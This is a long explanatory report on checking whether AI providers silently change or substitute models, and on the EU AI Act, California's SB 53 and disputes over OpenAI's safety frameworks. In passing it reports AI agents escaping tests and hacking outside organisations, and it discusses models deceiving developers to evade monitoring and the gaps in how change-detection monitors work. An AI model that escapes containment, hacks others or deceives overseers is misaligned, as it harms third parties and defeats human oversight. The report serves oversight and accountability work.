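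In a 23-day trial with daily checks, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In an entry for 29 January, the company reported that it had begun to redirect requests for an older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. But a customer who did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name and getting another model.

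### Tests for substituted models

A reseller may also not be supplying the model it advertises. A dishonest one could save money by sending a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model may give the same wrong figure for such a fact every time, while other models give different ones, so its errors can identify it. In a controlled test, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Of 28 endpoints tested from six resale platforms, seven did not match the advertised model.

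*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows why a mismatch does not prove cheating. Honest providers serve the same open model with different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, usually without documenting them. The paper's test first runs the genuine model under many such settings, then looks for individual answers that would be unlikely under all of them. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the settings they tried, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits.

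When a provider replaced 10 per cent of answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected the replacement in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A customer would also get that release if a provider quietly failed to upgrade.

### What an alarm means

Tests that run constantly raise many false alarms. If someone tests a model every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and reports a change whenever the *p*-value is below 5 per cent, a model that never changes will still produce about 438 alarms a year. Across 189 endpoints, that would be about 83,000. Since the hourly monitoring found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year, nearly every alarm would be false. To expect no more than one false alarm per endpoint per year, the tester would have to set the threshold at about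 0.01 per cent.

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule for this reason. They compared each 24 hours with the 24 before, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The experiments on altered models showed that the method can detect a single step of extra training, but the hourly monitoring could find only large and sudden changes. The count of 37 therefore probably leaves out many small changes. The monitoring would also miss gradual drift, because each day would look much like the day before.

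The test can confirm a change but cannot identify its cause, because a new chip, a new system prompt and a replacement model can all shift the same probabilities. It also does not measure how important the change is. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned numbers into text.

A monitor can also miss a real change. If a provider weakened a filter that acts only on questions about explosives, the reply to "x" would stay the same. Rare faults are easy to miss as well. In 2025, a fault initially misdirected 0.8 per cent of requests sent to one of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a monitor sending one request an hour would have been affected about once every five days.

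The provider may have changed the model to repair a security hole or make it more accurate, so a change does not imply wrongdoing. An alarm gives the customer a date and a reason to ask questions, but the provider may decline to answer, as Lambda and Nebius did.

### Whether a safety report describes the system on sale

A developer could answer many of these questions in advance by stating which version it tested and giving outsiders a way to confirm that customers receive that version. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far nine providers do this, using 29 questions about version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety reports and outside testing. They relied on public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access.

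The average score was 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives versions or dates in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents that customers can fix on one version | 5 |
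| Lists which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the system on sale is the one it tested | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |
| Has terms that clearly permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

Eight providers keep a public changelog, mostly for launches and prices. By the study's scoring, only three also record changes in how existing models behave, although its text gives the number as four. Two point out changes that affect safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

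OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which snapshot produced them. API customers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. If an auditor gets a different result from that snapshot, they cannot tell whether the card was wrong, their method was different, or OpenAI tested a different system.

Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its recent model names refer to fixed versions. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest result from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, though nobody can reproduce those results with the model on sale.

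Even with a perfect label, customers would have to trust the provider, because the API returns the name of a snapshot and nothing public proves that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name match those in the report. Providers also withdraw old versions, and once the last host removes a model, nobody outside the developer can test a claim about it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

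Contracts are another obstacle. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score in the study excluding inapplicable questions, prohibits use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. A dispute between two rivals is weak evidence of how a company would treat a university, and researchers have tested OpenAI's and xAI's models using log-probability tracking. Still, the legal risk may deter researchers who have no legal department.

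One person scored the providers in the study, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how often they update models silently, so a provider with a low score may not have changed its models at all.

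### Ways to make the link checkable

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files. Changing a single character in a file changes the hash, even if the model's name stays the same. Old versions remain available, so if a researcher includes the hash in a report, readers can use the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identifiers are feasible in a commercial service. A developer of a secret model could publish hashes too, since nobody can work out the weights from a hash. Customers would still have to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

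Ristea and Mavroudis discuss attestation, which would remove most of the need for that trust. The provider runs the model in a sealed part of a chip, which records the weights and settings at the start and signs every answer with a key tied to that record. If the provider changes anything, the record changes, and an auditor can see this without seeing the weights. The provider must still set the system up honestly, and a large commercial service would need special hardware and a great deal of engineering to run it. A provider could also prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that took several minutes to produce one such proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

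Both techniques can show that something changed, but not which changes a provider should have to report or test. Current rules use the terms "material" or "substantial" changes, mostly without a measurable threshold. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers.

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves results on a set of tests by more than a fixed amount, clearly alters what the model refuses to do, or adds a dangerous ability. The provider would have to repeat its safety evaluation.
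- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. The provider would have to update its documents.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the model's tools. The provider would have to log the change publicly within a fixed time.

A capability threshold of five points, for example, would require a new evaluation after the letter-sorting program switched to a cheaper model and went from catching 95 of every 100 urgent letters to catching 80. The component trigger would cover all three changes to Grok's prompt, but an employee who evades review is unlikely to file a notice, so changes would have to be logged automatically. The drift trigger has the same weakness as the detection methods, because it might react to new chips but miss a dangerous change to one narrow filter.

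Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the tests specified in the rules. They suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, since a duty to disclose changes is hard to enforce if the provider's contract forbids others to look for changes.

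## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document them before sale, monitor them afterwards and assess them again if they change substantially. It applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. High-risk systems either serve sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, or act as safety parts in products such as lifts and medical devices. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules.

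The rules for general-purpose models are in force. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 a company in Lisbon starts selling employers a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Developers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting files into folders, but not for software that profiles people, as this program does.

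Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before the first sale. The documentation must cover how the company built the program, what data it used, how accurate the program is for particular groups of people and what could go wrong. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For example, a report might record that the program, when tried on past applications, shortlisted 85 of every 100 applicants whom experienced recruiters had chosen to interview.

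Article 13 requires the company to give the employer instructions that state the program's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known conditions that could reduce that accuracy. The company writes that the program is for office jobs, that it finds 85 of every 100 suitable applicants, and that it is less reliable for people returning from a long career break.

Under the Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a system's intended purpose includes what the developer states in sales and promotional material. The developer therefore cannot limit that purpose by describing it more narrowly in the instructions than in its advertising.

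Before selling a hiring tool, the company assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the tool in a public EU database. No outside body inspects the tool before sale. The database entry must include the instructions for use, so anyone will be able to look up the figure of 85.

| Document or record | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | The developer, and any authority that asks for it |
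| Instructions for use | The employer, and the public through the database |
| Logs of the program's use | The developer and the employer, each for the logs it controls, and authorities on request |
| Serious-incident report | The national authority, which notifies the European Commission |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | The applicant |
| Explanation of the program's role in a decision | An applicant who asks, if the decision seriously affects them |

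A rejected job applicant will therefore know more than the tenant whose letter went unread, although the Act does not clearly require the employer to name the program.

Developers that claim the exemption for minor tasks must also register. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, removed the summary of their reasons for claiming it from the public database entry, but an authority can still ask for the developer's full assessment.

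### Monitoring the tool and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse evidence of how the program performs throughout its life, following a plan in the technical documentation. The Commission was going to set a binding template for these plans. The omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that developers can adapt their monitoring to their organisation. This also gives developers more freedom to choose measures that make their products look good.

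The easiest measure of a hiring tool is whether employers liked the people on the shortlist, but this would miss every good candidate the tool rejected, because nobody interviews the applicants at the bottom of the list. Hospital staff similarly did not see the sepsis cases that set off no alert. To find those candidates, recruiters would have to read a random sample of rejected applications.

Checking whether a hiring program rejects suitable applicants takes more reading than a company might expect. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are suitable, and the program shortlists 150. If it shortlists 85 of the suitable applicants, the other 15 are among the 850 rejected, and a sample of 200 rejections would contain three or four of them. If the program got worse and shortlisted only 70 suitable applicants, the same size sample would contain about seven. Chance could easily produce a difference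 that small, so the company would need to combine samples from several employers.

Employers must follow the instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months and pass relevant information to the developer. They must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

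The last category matters most for a hiring tool. Suppose an employer in Spain discovers that the program ranks applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones, which breaches EU law on age discrimination. The employer must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the developer must report to the Spanish authority as soon as it establishes that the program probably caused the breach, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If the fault harmed people in several countries, it might count as a "widespread infringement", which must be reported within two days.

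The developer must investigate, but it must inform the authority before making any change to the program, even a repair, that could affect later analysis of the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the public body that enforces equality law. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the rejected applicants.

The developer still has to judge whether a pattern in the rankings amounts to a breach of the law, which may be hard to establish within days. The Commission was due to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as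 a draft on a page that already gives the postponed dates for the reporting duty.

### When the tool changes

A developer must reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

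| Change to the hiring tool | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains it every six months, as the documentation describes, and it still finds at least 82 of every 100 suitable applicants | No, because the company planned the change and its limits |
| The company changes the colours on the employer's screen | No, because this does not affect compliance |
| The company switches to a cheaper language model without having planned to, and the tool finds only 70 | Probably, because accuracy is one of the requirements |
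| The company starts selling it to help employers choose whom to make redundant | Yes, if the first assessment covered only hiring |

Planned changes work much like the predetermined change control plans for US medical devices, except that no authority approves the hiring tool's plan in advance. The company must describe the changes in its technical documentation and explain how the tool will continue to comply. It must also list them in the instructions, so employers and the public can see which changes it may make.

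The developer is the first to decide whether an unplanned change is substantial. If it decides the change is not substantial, it must still keep its documentation up to date and its instructions correct. It would have to remove an advertised figure of 85, for example, if the figure was no longer true. But the Act does not require the developer to announce each update publicly, so a customer might not learn when the program got worse.

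An employer that substantially modifies the program takes over the developer's legal duties. The original developer must then help the employer, and the omnibus specifies that this help includes information about known limitations and ways the system can fail. If the program runs on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the program's developer will get. The omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. Even so, the program's developer may struggle to verify which model its supplier is running.

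Products released before the deadline are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. If the Lisbon company had started selling its program in November 2027, it could keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it made a "significant" change to the design. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and describe later changes as minor. Software that changes every few weeks may soon lose the exemption.

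### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

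The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a threshold also given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, secure them against theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model and keep old versions for ten years. The form marks which details are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies building on the model, and signatories only have to consider making them public.

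For models with systemic risk, a signatory to the Code of Practice writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also name who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A company that has named these people cannot easily claim later that nobody was in charge.

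The signatory then gives the AI Office a safety report on each model by the time of release. The report describes the model, the tests and safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must update it if something seriously undermines those reasons, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

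These triggers cover more than changes to the model's weights. But the Code focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users might not have required a new report.

The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release and not to retaliate against them for good-faith research. The rule against retaliation would reduce the legal risk that researchers face under ordinary terms of service.

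The reporting deadlines for serious incidents resemble those for high-risk systems.

| Result of the incident | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

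Under the Code, these are deadlines for a first report. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied.

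### What is in force in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
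| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are not in the postponed sections, so they took effect in August 2026, but they cover no systems until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

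The AI Office can demand documents from model developers, test their models, order changes and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the start of these powers, which include fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission first used the powers in August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked leading developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Over the summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary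 disclosures insufficient.

In November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

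It may be hard to show that the Act covers such incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and an escape from a closed test may not count as real-world testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

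OpenAI informed the AI Office of its July incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If the exclusion for research applies, a developer could cause serious harm during internal use without having to report it under the Act.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

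The AI Act creates duties towards authorities, and any fines go to public budgets. People who suffer harm need another law to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

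Suppose a phone app advises people with diabetes on their insulin doses. In March 2027 its maker releases an update, and a week later a user takes far too much insulin on the app's advice and goes to hospital. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could try to show that the defect had probably not existed when it first sold the app. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update under the maker's control, or when the maker fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe.

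The user cannot see what changed in March, but she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose its evidence. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a record of the app's advice before and after the update. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the maker does not disclose the relevant evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective, though the maker can still try to prove otherwise.

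The user must also prove that the defect caused her injury. The court presumes this if the product is defective and the injury is typical of such a defect. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely and the complexity of the evidence would make it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure.

This lets an individual obtain test records that otherwise only an authority could demand. The court also presumes a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a developer that skipped required tests could face that presumption, so having no records to disclose may not protect it.

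The directive will not help most rejected job applicants, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination by itself or lost income from a job that someone never got. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain in some of those cases, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Applicants will have to rely on national law against discrimination, perhaps using the explanation that the AI Act entitles them to request.

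### Self-assessment, secrecy and cost

Much of the Act relies on developers to assess themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Act's drafters limited outside inspection partly because few inspectors had the necessary expertise. Authorities can instead check afterwards, and developers can be fined for giving them false information.

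Checking afterwards requires staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in the months before its powers began. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Signatories to the Code have to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Withholding some details is reasonable because they could help attackers or competitors, and a company may be franker with a regulator than with the public. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has read a report carefully or accepted a weak one. The omnibus partly addresses this for products that a developer builds on its own model. If the AI Office finds that such a product breaks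 the law, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

The thresholds for changes are also vague. The general definition is defensible, because a single number would hardly suit both a hiring tool and a lift. Where the Commission has given a number, it measures computing power rather than behaviour. Its guidelines suggest that a company which modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Writing a new system prompt uses almost none, yet xAI's changes to Grok's prompt altered its answers for every user.

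Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus mainly postponed the problem. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is at most about €40 per customer if the Lisbon company has 1,000 customers, but up to €20,200 each if it has two, which could keep a small developer out of the market. The omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but they still have to test and monitor their systems.

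## California's law on frontier AI and the complaints against OpenAI

California's law on the most advanced AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law is far shorter than the EU's AI Act and leaves each developer to write most of its own obligations.

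Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a policy framework instead. SB 53 followed the group's report of June 2025. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

### Who must comply, and what they must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face fines.

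The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The flattery that ChatGPT users noticed in April 2025 would therefore fall outside the law.

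| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| Release report with intended uses, restrictions, languages and a way to contact the company | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | In the same release report | The public |
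| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |

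The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law does not specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be.

The law doesn't define a "substantially modified" model either. Each developer sets its own test for whether a model has changed enough to need a new release report, and must explain that test in its framework.

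A system card can serve as the release report. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A large developer must follow the framework it has published. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside evaluators at least two weeks to test every new model before release. California does not require any outside testing, but if the company releases a model after only three days, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, without showing that the model harmed anyone. By contrast, Google broke only a voluntary commitment when it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

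SB 53 separately prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly reported two weeks of testing because it relied on an evaluator's mistaken records would probably not violate the ban.

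That exception covers only statements, so a company that tested for three days, honestly believing this was enough, would still have failed to follow its framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be at least 3 per cent.

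### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

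Only the last can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, and it does not count during a test designed to provoke such deception. The definition therefore leaves out some serious events. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

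The summaries of risk from internal use give the state some information about models that the public has never seen. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish information about incidents once a year, but only in anonymised, combined form. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

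Employees may be the only people who know that a public statement is false. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

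An engineer in another department who discovers a false safety claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the AI law for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for the most severe risks.

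The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged within days that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

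The dispute depends on "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI maintains that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and this kind of autonomy. Three passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are relevant to this dispute.

| Passage | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
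|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | A model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | The Midas Project's if it applies to every such model, OpenAI's if it applies only to models with that autonomy |

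The first passage reads like an ordinary requirement, and a company that wanted a condition could easily have added one there. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the safeguards appear under the heading "risk-specific", beside a risk that involves autonomy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability and did not mention autonomy as a condition. But it added the word "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

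Before the complaint became news, OpenAI had conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and it promised to clarify what it meant in future versions. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's activity only afterwards, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the requirement applied than about what OpenAI had done.

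Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed grounds for believing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. According to the system card, the company had no robust tests for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

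OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it released the model as though it had ruled it out. If it had used the same rule for both, the extra safeguards would have applied under either reading.

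The complaint also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 in February. If it was, a sincere misreading would not excuse a failure to follow it, though a court might treat the violation as less severe. The court would first have to decide what the passage meant. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law itself broadly, in line with its purposes, but has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework.

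Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the passage did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and identified it as the company's framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four categories of risk and describes up to three tiers of increasing danger in each.

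In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since May, which were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework.

How much this matters depends on whether readers can work out the missing tier from the rating that OpenAI did publish.

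| Risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest ratings in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | High resembles tier 2, and Critical matches tier 3 almost word for word | Yes. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which corresponds to tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High and Critical match tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats | Mostly |
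| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There is no tier to work out |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly provisional | Self-improvement covers part of it | No |

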